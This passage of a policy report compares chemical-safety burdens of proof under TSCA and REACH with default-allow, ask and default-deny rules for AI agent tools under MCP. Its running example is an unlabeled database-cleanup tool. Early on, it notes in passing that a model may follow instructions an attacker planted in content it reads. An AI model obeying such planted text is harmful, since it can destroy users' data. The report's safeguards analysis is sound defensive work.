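# Who should have to show that an AI agent's tool is safe before it is used: evidence from chemicals law and agent tool ecosystems

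## Agent tools, labels and what a burden of proof decides

An AI agent is a language model that can call functions to read or change things outside the conversation, for instance to search a mailbox or change a database. These functions are called agent tools. Outside programmers write many of them, and many come with no reliable description of what they can do. Somebody therefore has to decide whether an agent may use such a tool until someone shows that it is dangerous, or only after someone shows that it is safe.

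Lawmakers have faced the same decision over industrial chemicals for half a century. In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the US Congress let chemicals already on the market stay there unless the government could show a risk. Thirty years later, the European Union reversed the rule in a regulation known as REACH, which made companies supply safety data. Both laws have much longer records than agent tools do, so chemicals law is a natural place to look for the long-term effects of either choice, but the comparison works only if we define the choice exactly.

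### How an agent calls a tool

Agents commonly connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools. A host is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant or a chat program; it runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls to the server. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how MCP software handles tools that can destroy things, reports that the official MCP registry lists tens of thousands of servers.

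Suppose a small company keeps its customer records in a database and connects an agent to it through a server written by an outside programmer. The host requests a list of the server's tools. One is named `clean_up_records`, has the description "Cleans up old records in a table", and takes a table name and a cutoff date as inputs. The host passes this information to the model. An employee then asks the agent to clean up the records of customers who have bought nothing for five years. The model selects the tool whose description fits and fills in the table name and date. The host forwards the call to the server, which runs its code and returns the text "412 records cleaned up". The model then reports to the employee that the job is done.

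The 412 rows may now be in an archive, from which anyone can restore them, or they may be gone. Nothing that passed between the server and the host shows which, because the tool's name, description and inputs are consistent with both outcomes. The programmer could have attached a label, a machine-readable statement of what a tool can do, which MCP calls an annotation. But Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that annotations are optional, and this programmer attached none. `clean_up_records` is therefore an unlabeled tool, meaning that its maker has not stated whether it changes, destroys or sends anything.

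A tool call can do damage even if no one intends harm. Yao and colleagues assume that the server and host are both honest, and still identify two ways a destructive call can go wrong. The model can misread the task, or it can follow an instruction that an attacker planted in something it read. In both cases, a person can prevent the damage only if the host or the server holds the call back until she approves it.

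MCP's design leaves most of the work of stopping unsafe tools to the host. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and handling the user's consent, while servers "should be extremely easy to build". This helps get many servers built, but it leaves the safety decision with a party that may know very little about the code behind the tool.

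### Burden, standard and default

If the company's security officer reviews `clean_up_records` before anyone uses it, she has to settle three things that people tend to treat as one when they talk about "the burden of proof" in everyday speech.

The burden of proof, in the strict sense, determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing. For example, the programmer might have to show that the tool only archives, or the officer might have to show that it deletes.

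Another question is the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be, whoever produces it. The officer might accept the programmer's label, or she might insist on reading the source code or testing the tool on a copy of the database. In *Burden of Proof*, the legal economist Kaplow (2012) separates this question from the burden of producing evidence, and points out that a stricter standard lets fewer harmful things through but stops more harmless ones. He finds the usual legal formulas a poor guide to how strict the standard should be, and compares them with medicine, where nobody would decide every operation by asking whether the patient is more than 50% likely to be ill. A doctor weighs how much the treatment helps the sick against how much it harms the healthy. By the same reasoning, weak evidence can be enough to approve a tool that fetches the weather, but should not be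 enough for one that may erase a customer list.

MCP in effect already sets a standard of proof, because hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If the programmer labels `clean_up_records` harmless, he has offered some evidence, but a host with no reason to trust his server should not rely on the label.

The remaining choice is the default that applies while there is no adequate evidence. Under default-allow, the agent may use the tool until someone shows that it is dangerous, while default-deny blocks the tool until someone shows that it is safe enough. Ask-by-default is in between and requires a person's approval before each use.

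The default usually determines who bears the burden of proof. A programmer who wants users has a motive to prove a tool safe if it stays blocked until then, but gains little from doing so if the tool runs anyway, which leaves the testing to whoever is worried. The default and the burden can also be set separately. A catalog of tools could block `clean_up_records` while its own staff test it, which is default-deny with the burden on the catalog. It could also leave the tool available and give the programmer ninety days to supply a label, which is default-allow with the burden on the programmer. The standard of proof varies independently of both, and a weak standard can make them ineffective, since a default-deny rule that accepts any label from anyone is barely stricter than default-allow.

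Legal writing on precaution makes nearly the same distinctions. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defines the principle in two parts. Regulation should presumptively apply to a product that poses a serious threat, even when the science is uncertain, and the product's proponent bears the burden of overcoming that presumption. Legislation determines what the proponent must show, which might be that the product poses no substantial risk or that its benefits outweigh its risks. The default regulation can be mild, since Sachs includes warning requirements and restrictions on use as well as outright bans.

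The best-known critic of this principle, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, objects that it forbids every course of action, even doing nothing, because refusing a product carries its own risks. The objection has some force for tools. While `clean_up_records` is blocked, the employee may type a deletion command by hand and get it wrong. Sachs answers that shifting the burden of proof still allows tradeoffs, since a law can require the proponent to prove that a product's benefits exceed its costs. That seems to answer the objection that the principle forbids everything. Waiting still has drawbacks, though, and how serious they are is a factual question that no definition can settle.

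The US and the EU each use both defaults. Sachs cites the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs as default-deny, though he otherwise faults the US for putting the burden on government. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy, says that consumers must in most cases demonstrate that a product on the market is dangerous, with exceptions for medicines, pesticides and food additives. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes prior approval as a reversal of the burden, because authorities treat a product as dangerous until businesses do the scientific work to show otherwise. Where no approval procedure exists, the Commission allowed the burden to be placed on the producer in particular cases but rejected this as a general rule.

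Asking the user for approval by default does not produce evidence that a tool is safe. The MCP specification says a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, which is a recommendation; its binding rules use "MUST". In March 2026, the protocol's maintainers described a case that favors asking, in which a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent selects a tool named `delete_file`, and a dialog lists what will be deleted. With `clean_up_records`, the dialog can show only a name, a table and a date. The employee knows what she wants, but she has no more information than the model about what the code will do, so asking her puts the burden of proof on someone with little means of meeting it.

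### Fail-safe defaults

Default-deny has a long history in computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing shared computer systems. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, a system denies access by default and grants it only under specified conditions.

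They gave two practical reasons. First, the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of the objects in it, and it is safer if nobody has permission to use those by default. Second, a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person soon notices, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let someone in, which normal use may never reveal. For example, an employee will complain the same afternoon if the host wrongly blocks `clean_up_records`, but if the host wrongly allows it, the company may not notice the missing rows until an old customer calls a year later.

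Yao and colleagues apply the principle of fail-safe defaults to a gap in MCP. A server can send the user a question before it acts, but only if the host can relay it, and the specification doesn't define what the server should do when the host can't. Under the principle, the server should refuse to act (fail closed) rather than go ahead without asking (fail open).

The 1975 paper also contains something close to ask-by-default. Its glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives people a chance to judge whether the access is needed and so discourages abuse. Whether that works depends partly on another of the eight principles, psychological acceptability, which requires a protection mechanism to be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly.

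Saltzer and Schroeder regarded the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, questions whether denial is still the safe choice in connected cars and planes, where refusing a command can itself do damage. Similarly, delaying an agent's use of a tool that closes a valve could do more harm than delaying its access to a customer database. The principle is also harder to apply to whole products than to computer access, because a locked-out employee can complain, whereas people who would have benefited from a product that never appeared do not know what they missed.

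### Four gates

The discussion so far has covered only one gatekeeper, the officer, but a default can apply to a tool at four points before it is used, each with a different person or body in charge.

| Gate | Who sets the default | What default-deny would mean for `clean_up_records` |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislature or regulator | Nobody may offer the tool until its maker files evidence of what it does |
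| Listing in a catalog | Operator of the catalog | The tool stays unlisted until a reviewer passes it |
| Installation | User or employer | No agent in the company can reach the tool until the security officer approves it |
| Each call | Maker of the host, or whoever configures it | The host refuses the call unless it has adequate evidence about the tool |

The four gates can apply different rules. A catalog may list anything while a company installs only what it has approved, and the host may then ask about every call or about none. Any one gate can stop a tool that has to pass all four. But strictness has different effects at different gates. A legislature or a large catalog controls access to users, which the programmer wants, so it can make him produce evidence in return. The host can ask only the employee at the moment of the call.

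When a tool is checked also matters. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access, and they advised being skeptical of schemes that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Relying on approval at installation is such a scheme. If the programmer rewrites `clean_up_records` in March so that it deletes records instead of archiving them, the officer's January approval applies only to the old version.

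MCP's written default is to treat an unlabeled tool as possibly destructive. But the maintainers wrote in the same March post that, in practice, most client software treats a tool as trusted once it is installed and makes no further distinction.

### The two chemicals laws and four measures

TSCA gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over chemicals from manufacture to disposal. *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a comparison of the two laws by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that EPA's inventory then held more than 82,000 chemicals. About 62,000 of them were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979. These are the "existing" chemicals, and those added later are "new". Under the original act, a company had to notify EPA before making a new chemical and submit any data it had, but it had to produce more data only if EPA issued a rule requiring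 it. To restrict an existing chemical, EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk. Congress amended the act in 2016.

REACH, short for Registration, Evaluation and Authorization of Chemicals, took effect on June 1, 2007. A company must register any chemical, new or existing, that it produces above set volumes, and must submit a dossier of safety data. For substances of very high concern, the company also needs an authorization, which it generally gets by showing that it can adequately control the risks.

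The two laws cover similar products but deliberately start from opposite defaults. Applegate (2008), in *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH*, calls them "a matched pair" and reads the European Commission's 2001 policy paper, on which REACH rests, as an extended critique of TSCA. He also stresses that they have much in common, including attention to cost and to degrees of risk. REACH's drafters could learn from thirty years of American experience, while TSCA's had nothing comparable. A difference in results between the two laws may therefore be due partly to the default and partly to everything else that changed between 1976 and 2006.

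This report compares the laws with each other, and later with agent tools, on four measures: data gaps, compliance cost, innovation and harm. A data gap is safety information that a rule requires or a decision needs, but that does not exist, is not public or is too poor to use. The missing label on `clean_up_records` is a small example. Compliance cost is what it takes to produce and check the evidence, including the time of people who must answer prompts. Innovation covers the new products that reach users and those that a rule delays or blocks. Harm means actual injury or loss. A law can do well on one measure and badly on another, and a complete dossier does not show that the law prevented any illness. For chemicals, harm is also the hardest of the four to trace to a cause because, as Applegate notes, the nature of toxic injury often makes causation very difficult to prove.

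## TSCA and existing chemicals: allowed unless the regulator proves a risk

Under the 1976 act, EPA's inventory of chemicals in US commerce separated existing chemicals from new ones. The roughly 62,000 existing chemicals could stay on the market without any safety testing. Exempting existing products from a rule that applies to new ones is called grandfathering. The act allowed EPA to review the grandfathered chemicals but, as GAO pointed out in 2005, generally did not require the agency to do so or set a deadline or method for the reviews.

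To restrict one of these chemicals, EPA had to get data on it and then show that the data justified a restriction, and the act made both steps hard.

### Evidence needed to get evidence

To make a company test an existing chemical, EPA had to issue a regulation called a test rule. It first had to find that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that companies made it in substantial quantities and people or the environment were, or might be, substantially exposed to it.

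The risk route is circular, because EPA needs some sign of danger before it can order the test that would reveal the danger. Under a similar rule, the security officer could ask what `clean_up_records` does only after showing that it might delete something. The exposure route avoids this problem in principle, because it does not require evidence of toxicity. But EPA then needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with the chemical, whether they breathed it in or absorbed it through the skin, and how much they took in over what period. It had to estimate most of this, because nobody could measure exposure to thousands of chemicals in homes and workplaces.

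EPA officials told GAO that finishing a test rule took between two and ten years. In 1994, they had estimated that issuing one cost the agency about $68,500 to $234,000. Some toxicity tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the government could spend nearly as much ordering a test as the company would spend running it.

From 1979, EPA tried to get chemicals tested faster by negotiating voluntary agreements with companies, until a federal court in New York ruled in 1984 that it could not substitute these agreements for the procedure Congress had set. In 1986 EPA created enforceable consent agreements, which it can use without a finding of risk or exposure and which usually lead to testing within a year. However, the company must agree, and by 2005 these agreements covered only about 60 chemicals.

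Under TSCA, EPA obtained test data on few existing chemicals and reviewed few of them. Fourteen years after the act passed, GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) counted six chemicals for which EPA had complete test data, and EPA had not finished assessing those. By 2005 EPA had issued test rules for 185 chemicals. GAO compares this number with both the 62,000 original chemicals and the full inventory of about 82,000, and it is at most 0.3% of either. Including consent agreements raises the share to about 0.4% at most. EPA had internally reviewed an estimated 2% of the original chemicals.

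Even chemicals made or imported in large amounts often lacked basic public safety data, according to a study EPA published in 1998. EPA searched for publicly available data on 2,863 chemicals, each produced or imported in amounts above a million pounds in 1990. It checked for six basic kinds of test result, the internationally agreed minimum for a first screening of a chemical's toxicity and its fate in the environment. About 7% of the chemicals had all six, 50% had between one and five, and 43%, or about 1,230 chemicals, had none.

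EPA counted only data it could readily find, so the study may have missed results that some companies held. Everyone else still lacks the data that a company keeps in its files, but disclosure would fill that gap without another test.

### Why testing did not pay

A company can lawfully keep selling a solvent that nobody has tested. If it pays for a test and the result reasonably supports the conclusion that the solvent poses a substantial risk, TSCA requires the company to tell EPA immediately, which gives EPA a sign of danger it previously lacked. If the result is good, the company gains no new permission and generally has no duty to report it.

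A company can expect to profit from testing a chemical only if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *c* + *pL*, where *c* is the cost of the test, *p* is the chance of a bad result, *L* is what a bad result would cost the company, and *b* is what a good result would earn it. For a chemical already on sale under TSCA, *b* is close to zero, so the test is a bad investment even if the company is almost sure that its product is harmless. If the company could not sell the chemical without a good result, *b* would be the entire profit from selling it.

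In practice *b* was not quite zero, since a customer might ask for data or a company might worry about lawsuits. But a company that tested voluntarily also paid for the tests alone. A test rule binds every manufacturer and processor of a chemical, whereas a consent agreement generally binds only its signers, whose competitors can keep selling the same substance.

EPA tried to get around this problem with the High Production Volume Challenge, which it launched in 1998 with industry and environmental groups. It asked companies to sponsor the chemicals they made or imported in the largest amounts. A sponsor promised a minimum set of data, which it could supply by collecting existing results, predicting the chemical's properties with models or running new tests.

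The program included about 2,800 chemicals, roughly fifteen times as many as EPA had reached with test rules in a quarter of a century. By 2005, companies had not agreed to provide data for some 300 of them, and GAO still counted more than 200 a year later. Nothing indicates how dangerous these chemicals were, but a company that suspects a bad result has a strong reason to stay out of a voluntary program.

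The program was also built around production volumes reported for 1990, and EPA had no plan for getting test data on chemicals that companies made in small amounts at the time but might later make in large ones. Seven years after the launch, EPA had not adopted a method for deciding which of the sponsored chemicals needed closer study. Even with the data, the burden of proof stayed with EPA, which had to show an unreasonable risk before it could restrict a chemical.

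### The asbestos ban

Under section 6, EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict an existing chemical. The act did not define the term, but it required EPA to consider the chemical's effects on health, its benefits, the availability of substitutes and the economic consequences of a rule. EPA then had to choose the "least burdensome" requirement that would protect people adequately.

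Courts had to strike down any such rule that lacked "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. This standard is lower than the balance of the evidence but higher than the one courts normally apply to federal regulations. By 2013, according to GAO, EPA had used section 6 to ban or limit only five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals.

EPA chose asbestos as its test case. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and manufacturers used it in brakes, pipes, roofing and insulation. People who inhale its dust can develop lung cancer and other fatal diseases. EPA began work on a rule in 1979 and compiled a record of 45,000 pages. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 EPA issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in three stages by 1996.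 It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved in the future were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

Manufacturers sued EPA, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled unanimously in their favor in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges objected to what EPA had left out, but they did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous.

Most importantly, EPA had not properly evaluated alternatives to a ban. It had compared a world with no further regulation to a world with no asbestos, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. The court read the act as ranking EPA's options from warning labels up to a total ban, and held that EPA had to start with labels and work up, calculating the costs and benefits of each option. EPA had skipped this because it believed that no level of exposure was free of risk,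 but the court said Congress had not required it to eliminate all risk.

EPA had also counted the lives saved only up to 2000 and treated all later ones as "unquantified benefits", although a twenty-year-old starting work in 1991 would remain at risk for decades after 2000. This cutoff made parts of the ban look extremely expensive for the number of lives saved. On EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, and banning asbestos shingles would cost $72 million to $106 million per life. EPA argued that the uncounted lives justified the cost, but the court refused to accept an unknown number of lives as justification.

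EPA's strongest case was for banning asbestos brakes, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the asbestos deaths it expected to prevent. The judges said they would have been tempted to uphold this part of the ban if the manufacturers had disputed only the figures for asbestos. But a study that EPA had commissioned from mechanical engineers left open whether replacement brakes without asbestos would be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones, and EPA had not estimated how many people might die in crashes. It also had not assessed the cancer risk from substitutes for asbestos pipe, although it conceded that making PVC pipe might be about as dangerous.

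Finally, EPA had introduced a new method of estimating exposure after the hearings closed, and the manufacturers never had a chance to challenge it. For some gaskets, this method accounted for about 80% of the expected benefit.

Some of the banned products had no substitute yet. EPA argued that this did little harm because a company could apply for an exemption if none appeared. The Fifth Circuit objected that the company would then have to convince EPA that the exemption was justified, and said EPA could not reduce its own burden of proof by shifting it to companies.

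The court let EPA ban asbestos products that were already out of production when the rule appeared, and accepted that EPA could ban uses that nobody had yet invented. Products still being sold, to which people were actually exposed, were therefore the hardest to ban.

The judges sent the rule back for EPA to repair, but EPA never reissued it. Nor did EPA try to ban another existing chemical under section 6 in the 25 years before Congress changed the law. Many officials, environmental groups and legislators concluded that the act was unworkable because EPA could not use it to ban even asbestos.

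Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, disputes this using archival documents, many never before seen outside EPA. She argues that weighing costs against benefits did not make the ban fail. In her account, EPA refused to fully quantify the harms or put a monetary value on the benefits, though it had the information to do so, and it lost time fighting the White House budget office over whether the workplace safety regulator should handle asbestos instead.

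The opinion supports much of her argument. EPA could have counted deaths after 2000 and estimated the cost of a few intermediate options. It seems that at least the brakes ban could have survived. But asbestos was about the easiest chemical for which to meet the burden, because EPA could draw on a hundred studies and decades of sick workers. For the high-volume chemicals with no public data at all, EPA would have needed a test rule before it could start the analysis the court required.

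### The case for the 1976 design

Industry representatives told GAO that EPA already had the powers it needed. EPA could order companies to hand over the test and exposure data they held, then use the data to decide which chemicals warranted new tests. This approach spares companies the cost of testing thousands of substances that nobody has reason to suspect.

The "least burdensome" rule also had a rationale. Its Senate sponsor said Congress did "not want to give the Administrator unlimited authority" to impose a severe control where a milder one would work. The Fifth Circuit added that banning almost any product would make the world safer, so showing that a product poses some danger cannot be enough to justify a ban. The brake example also shows that a ban can kill people if the regulator does not examine what will replace the product.

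The argument about existing data is weak, because an order to hand over data produces nothing if no one has run the tests. EPA officials also said that writing one rule to collect old data and another to require new data was slow and costly. The argument about substitutes is much better, because somebody should have compared the brakes. But that doesn't mean EPA had to do it, since the companies that made brakes were better placed to test them.

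### What changed in 2016

With little federal action, the states passed their own laws on chemical harms and had more than 1,100 by the 2010s. Manufacturers wanted uniform federal rules because they cannot easily make a different version of a product for each state. According to Rothschild, Democrats blamed cost-benefit analysis for the asbestos defeat, and they got costs removed from the decision about whether a risk is unreasonable. In return, they accepted more federal power to override state laws. Rothschild considers this a bad trade because it left the underlying problems in place.

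The 2016 amendments made EPA's reviews of existing chemicals mandatory, with deadlines, beginning with ten chemicals. They removed the words "least burdensome", though cost still matters when EPA chooses among possible restrictions. They also let EPA order new tests for a risk evaluation without first writing a rule or finding that the chemical may be dangerous. EPA therefore no longer needs evidence of possible danger to order the tests that could provide it, at least for chemicals it has selected for evaluation. As before, a chemical remains on sale while EPA evaluates it, and EPA has to establish the risk.

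EPA completed evaluations of the first ten chemicals by January 2021 and issued final rules for five of them in 2024: chrysotile asbestos, methylene chloride, trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. Five rules in eight years is much faster than five in the act's first 37 years, but it is still slow. In 2023 GAO warned that without better workforce planning, EPA would probably keep struggling to find the staff it needs to meet its deadlines.

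Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, a law firm's 2026 summary, lists three more chemicals for which EPA still had to issue final rules and fourteen for which it had to propose them. Including the five with finished rules, roughly twenty chemicals had a finding of unreasonable risk a decade after the amendments. EPA was also preparing to amend its rules on perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride.

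### *East Fork v. EPA*

Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* noted that, at the start of the year, no court had ruled on a restriction that followed the new evaluation process. On September 15, the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the asbestos ban, decided a challenge to the rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint removers and many industrial processes.

EPA had evaluated 53 uses of the solvent in 2020. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (2026), the agency found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them and none in the other six. It later replaced these separate findings with a single finding for the "whole chemical". The 2024 rule covered all 53 uses, prohibiting 40 and allowing 13 under strict controls. For those 13, it limited the eight-hour average concentration in workplace air to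 2 parts per million, compared with the existing federal workplace limit of 25.

The court vacated both the rule and the risk finding. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) explains that the court held that EPA must judge each use separately and may regulate only as far as necessary to remove the unreasonable risk. The court also found no substantial evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, an assumption that conflicted with EPA's past practice and with workplace standards. Bergeson & Campbell's *The East Fork Decision* (2026) adds that EPA cannot dismiss information in the record without robust justification. The court rejected a petition from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted stricter regulation.

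The ruling shows that much of the 1976 burden survived the amendments. Congress deleted the "least burdensome" requirement, but EPA must still justify how far each restriction goes, and that work now grows with the number of uses a chemical has. A widely used chemical is therefore harder to regulate than one with few uses, even though more people may be exposed to it.

It also matters that a government agency bore the burden of proof, because an agency's willingness to carry it can change. In May 2025, after a change of administration, EPA told the court it would no longer defend two of its legal positions in the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). EPA was also rewriting its general procedure for risk evaluations. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), the proposal would abandon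 the whole-chemical approach and let EPA leave out uses and exposures it considers unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk.

EPA can also lose under the substantial-evidence standard for regulating too little. Beveridge & Diamond report that another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated. After a loss like this, the unregulated exposures continue until EPA acts, whereas a loss for regulating too much removes existing restrictions. After *East Fork*, companies no longer had to comply with the 2024 bans or exposure limits for methylene chloride. In mid-2026 the Fifth Circuit was still considering a challenge to the chrysotile rule, EPA's second attempt to ban asbestos, which it had issued 33 years after losing the first case.

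## US review of new chemicals before and after 2016: from silence as consent to a required finding

The 1976 act was always stricter with new chemicals than with those already on the market, but until 2016 companies could manufacture a new chemical unless EPA objected. Since the 2016 amendments, EPA must make a finding about each new chemical before anyone may manufacture it. Because the agency, the industry and most of the paperwork stayed the same, the change is about as close as chemicals law comes to an experiment on the default, although EPA's budget, staff and political leadership also changed.

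### Ninety days' notice

A company that wants to make or import a new chemical must first send EPA a premanufacture notice, which identifies the chemical and describes its uses, environmental releases and worker exposure. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) explains that, under the original act, the company could start manufacturing 90 days later unless EPA had determined that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and had acted on it. If the security officer worked under this rule, the agent could use `clean_up_records` after 90 days unless she had objected, even if she had never opened the file.

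Most of the notices contained no test data of any kind, and only about 15% contained health or safety data, according to an EPA estimate that GAO reported in 2005. EPA filled the gaps by comparing new chemicals with similar ones and by using computer models to predict properties that nobody had measured. If a new solvent had nearly the same structure as a well-studied one, for example, reviewers assumed that it would have similar effects.

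EPA still works this way. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) describes a 13-step review in which EPA staff examine a substance's chemistry, where it goes in the environment, its hazards and people's exposure to it, using predictive models where they have no measurements. The method costs little and needs no animal testing, but the reliability of an analogy depends on the data on the older chemical. Because companies had tested so few existing chemicals, EPA had fewer good comparisons for new ones.

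Few notices led to any action. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* counts 40,151 premanufacture notices since 1979. EPA issued orders or rules restricting about 8% of these chemicals, and companies withdrew their notices for another 5% when they saw that EPA was likely to act. Companies agreed to pause the review and run tests even less often, in about 300 of the first 32,000 cases, according to EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments*.

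EPA told GAO that it had made a formal determination on about 20% of submissions before 2016. For most of the others, the 90-day review period ran out without one. Sometimes a reviewer had seen no problem with the chemical, and sometimes there was too little information to see one, but an outsider could not tell which.

### What EPA must now find

The amended act gives EPA five possible findings. If EPA finds that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start production. EPA must restrict or ban a chemical that it finds does present such a risk. It must issue an order if it lacks the information to judge the risk, concludes that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, or expects large volumes and substantial exposure.

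An order can cap production, require protective equipment or make the company test the chemical, sometimes before any sale. In a consent order, the company agrees to the terms. Because the order binds only that company, EPA generally follows it with a "significant new use rule", which requires anyone else to notify EPA before departing from the terms. These rules often arrive late. *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, by Prero, Culleen and colleagues, counts 148 chemicals for which EPA had yet to propose a rule and 194 for which it had yet to finish one.

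The burden of proof for a new chemical is now split between the company and EPA. If information is missing, the company faces delays and restrictions, whereas an existing chemical would stay on sale. But Congress did not prescribe a minimum set of tests for a notice, so EPA's scientists still do most of the work of producing the missing evidence.

This helps explain why the new default did not lead companies to include much test data in their notices. A good test result is worth more to a company than it was before 2016, because it could clear a product for sale. But the company doesn't know in advance which test EPA will want, and EPA may use its models to clear the chemical without the company paying for a test, so the company has reason to file first and test only if asked. Of 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed for its 2025 report, 12 wanted clearer information about the process or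 what to submit. One said that EPA would not identify the chemicals it had used as analogues, so the manufacturer could not judge whether the comparison was fair.

A required finding also gives opponents a decision to challenge, and they had nothing comparable when EPA consented by staying silent. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two non-governmental organizations sued EPA in August 2026 over its approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors.

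### The record after the switch

EPA applied the new rule to notices it was already reviewing. *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*, a law firm's account, puts these at 334. EPA (2016) reported that it had re-reviewed the most urgent, about 115 notices still within their 90 days, and decided them all in time. It did not keep up that pace, and the law firm's account says the queue had grown to about 600 by January 2017.

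GAO's 2023 report includes EPA's decisions for each year. The table below gives the five complete calendar years. The middle columns cover premanufacture notices, and the last column covers requests for a lighter review of chemicals with low volumes or low exposure.

| Year | Allowed without restrictions | Allowed with restrictions | Held until tested | Decided within 90 days | Exemption requests denied |
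|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 39 | 277 | 6 | 7% | 60 of 362 |
| 2018 | 56 | 149 | 2 | 3% | 1 of 273 |
| 2019 | 239 | 53 | 0 | 14% | 1 of 258 |
| 2020 | 130 | 103 | 4 | 8% | 2 of 204 |
| 2021 | 36 | 48 | 1 | 6% | 64 of 216 |

EPA did not ban any new chemical outright in these years. It imposed conditions on some, and companies withdrew others. From June 2016 to May 2022, companies withdrew 380 notices, about one for every four that EPA decided. Some of those chemicals may have been dangerous, and companies may have dropped others because the review took too long.

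The share of chemicals under restrictions fell from 88% in 2017 to 18% in 2019, although the statute had not changed. Part of this drop reflects the form of regulation, since the unrestricted column includes chemicals for which EPA wrote a significant new use rule instead of an order. The rise in exemption denials is harder to explain this way. EPA denied four requests in three years and then, after a change of administration, 64 in one year. Requiring a finding forces an agency to decide, but the agency still has a great deal of discretion over how strict to be.

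EPA now normally restricts new chemicals. Prero and colleagues report that it regulated 84% of the chemicals it decided on in fiscal 2025, and Beveridge & Diamond counted only 13 "not likely" findings in roughly the first half of 2026. But the trend began before the 2016 amendments. In fiscal 2013 to 2015, EPA's orders and rules on new chemicals equaled about a quarter of the notices it received, three times the average since 1979.

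Reviews also became slow. In every year from 2017 to 2021, more than half of the reviews EPA completed had taken over 180 days. EPA told GAO that it did not think it had missed the 90-day deadline, because companies had almost always agreed to suspend the clock. Companies can refuse a suspension, but they may then get a restrictive order instead of a favorable finding, so their consent doesn't show that the delay was harmless.

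The speed of the old system is easy to overstate, because it never required EPA to reach a conclusion within 90 days, and for most notices EPA reached no formal conclusion at all. In 2016, companies lost the date on which they could start production whether or not EPA had reached a conclusion.

The backlog of new chemical reviews has risen and fallen under the new law. According to the same law firm's account, it fell from 600 to about 150. An EPA official quoted in Rizzuto's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* recalled a backlog of 500 in 2019 and 200 in 2021. Beveridge & Diamond counted 571 as of June 1, 2026. These sources may not all count the same things, but the required finding alone can't explain swings this large.

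Of 453 new chemicals under review in late May, 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had been waiting for more than a year, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group. Newer cases may be moving faster. Prero and colleagues report that the 18 notices EPA both received and decided in fiscal 2025 took less than six months on average, but that average excludes any notice received that year that was still pending.

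### Did the required finding reduce innovation?

The American Chemistry Council says that it did, and points out that companies still file fewer notices than before the amendments. EPA received about 640 notices a year in fiscal 2010 to 2015, including those for new uses and for microorganisms. By GAO's figures, it received about 310 a year from June 2016 to November 2024, and 192 in fiscal 2024. Exemption requests also fell, but less steeply, from about 440 a year before the amendments to 242 in fiscal 2024.

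Companies do not go on to make every chemical they submit for review, however. They must tell EPA when they begin manufacturing, and in fiscal 2010 to 2015 they reported about 62 starts for every 100 premanufacture notices they filed. If the new rule mainly discouraged speculative filings, the number of chemicals reaching customers fell by less than the number of notices.

The timing also raises a problem for the Council's account, which puts the steepest fall in fiscal 2017. EPA's table lists 189 premanufacture notices from October 2015 to June 21, 2016, the day before the amendments took effect. That is about 260 a year, compared with 589 the previous year. The table gives no overall total for fiscal 2016, and the count may be incomplete. If it is complete, notices fell by more than half before the amendments took effect. Companies may have held back notices while Congress was finishing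 the bill, or moved to the exemption route, where requests were running above the previous year's rate.

Fees are a weaker rival explanation. The amendments let EPA recover up to 25% of its costs from companies, but EPA did not finalize its fee rule until October 2018, after the sharpest drop. Fees may have helped keep the numbers low since then.

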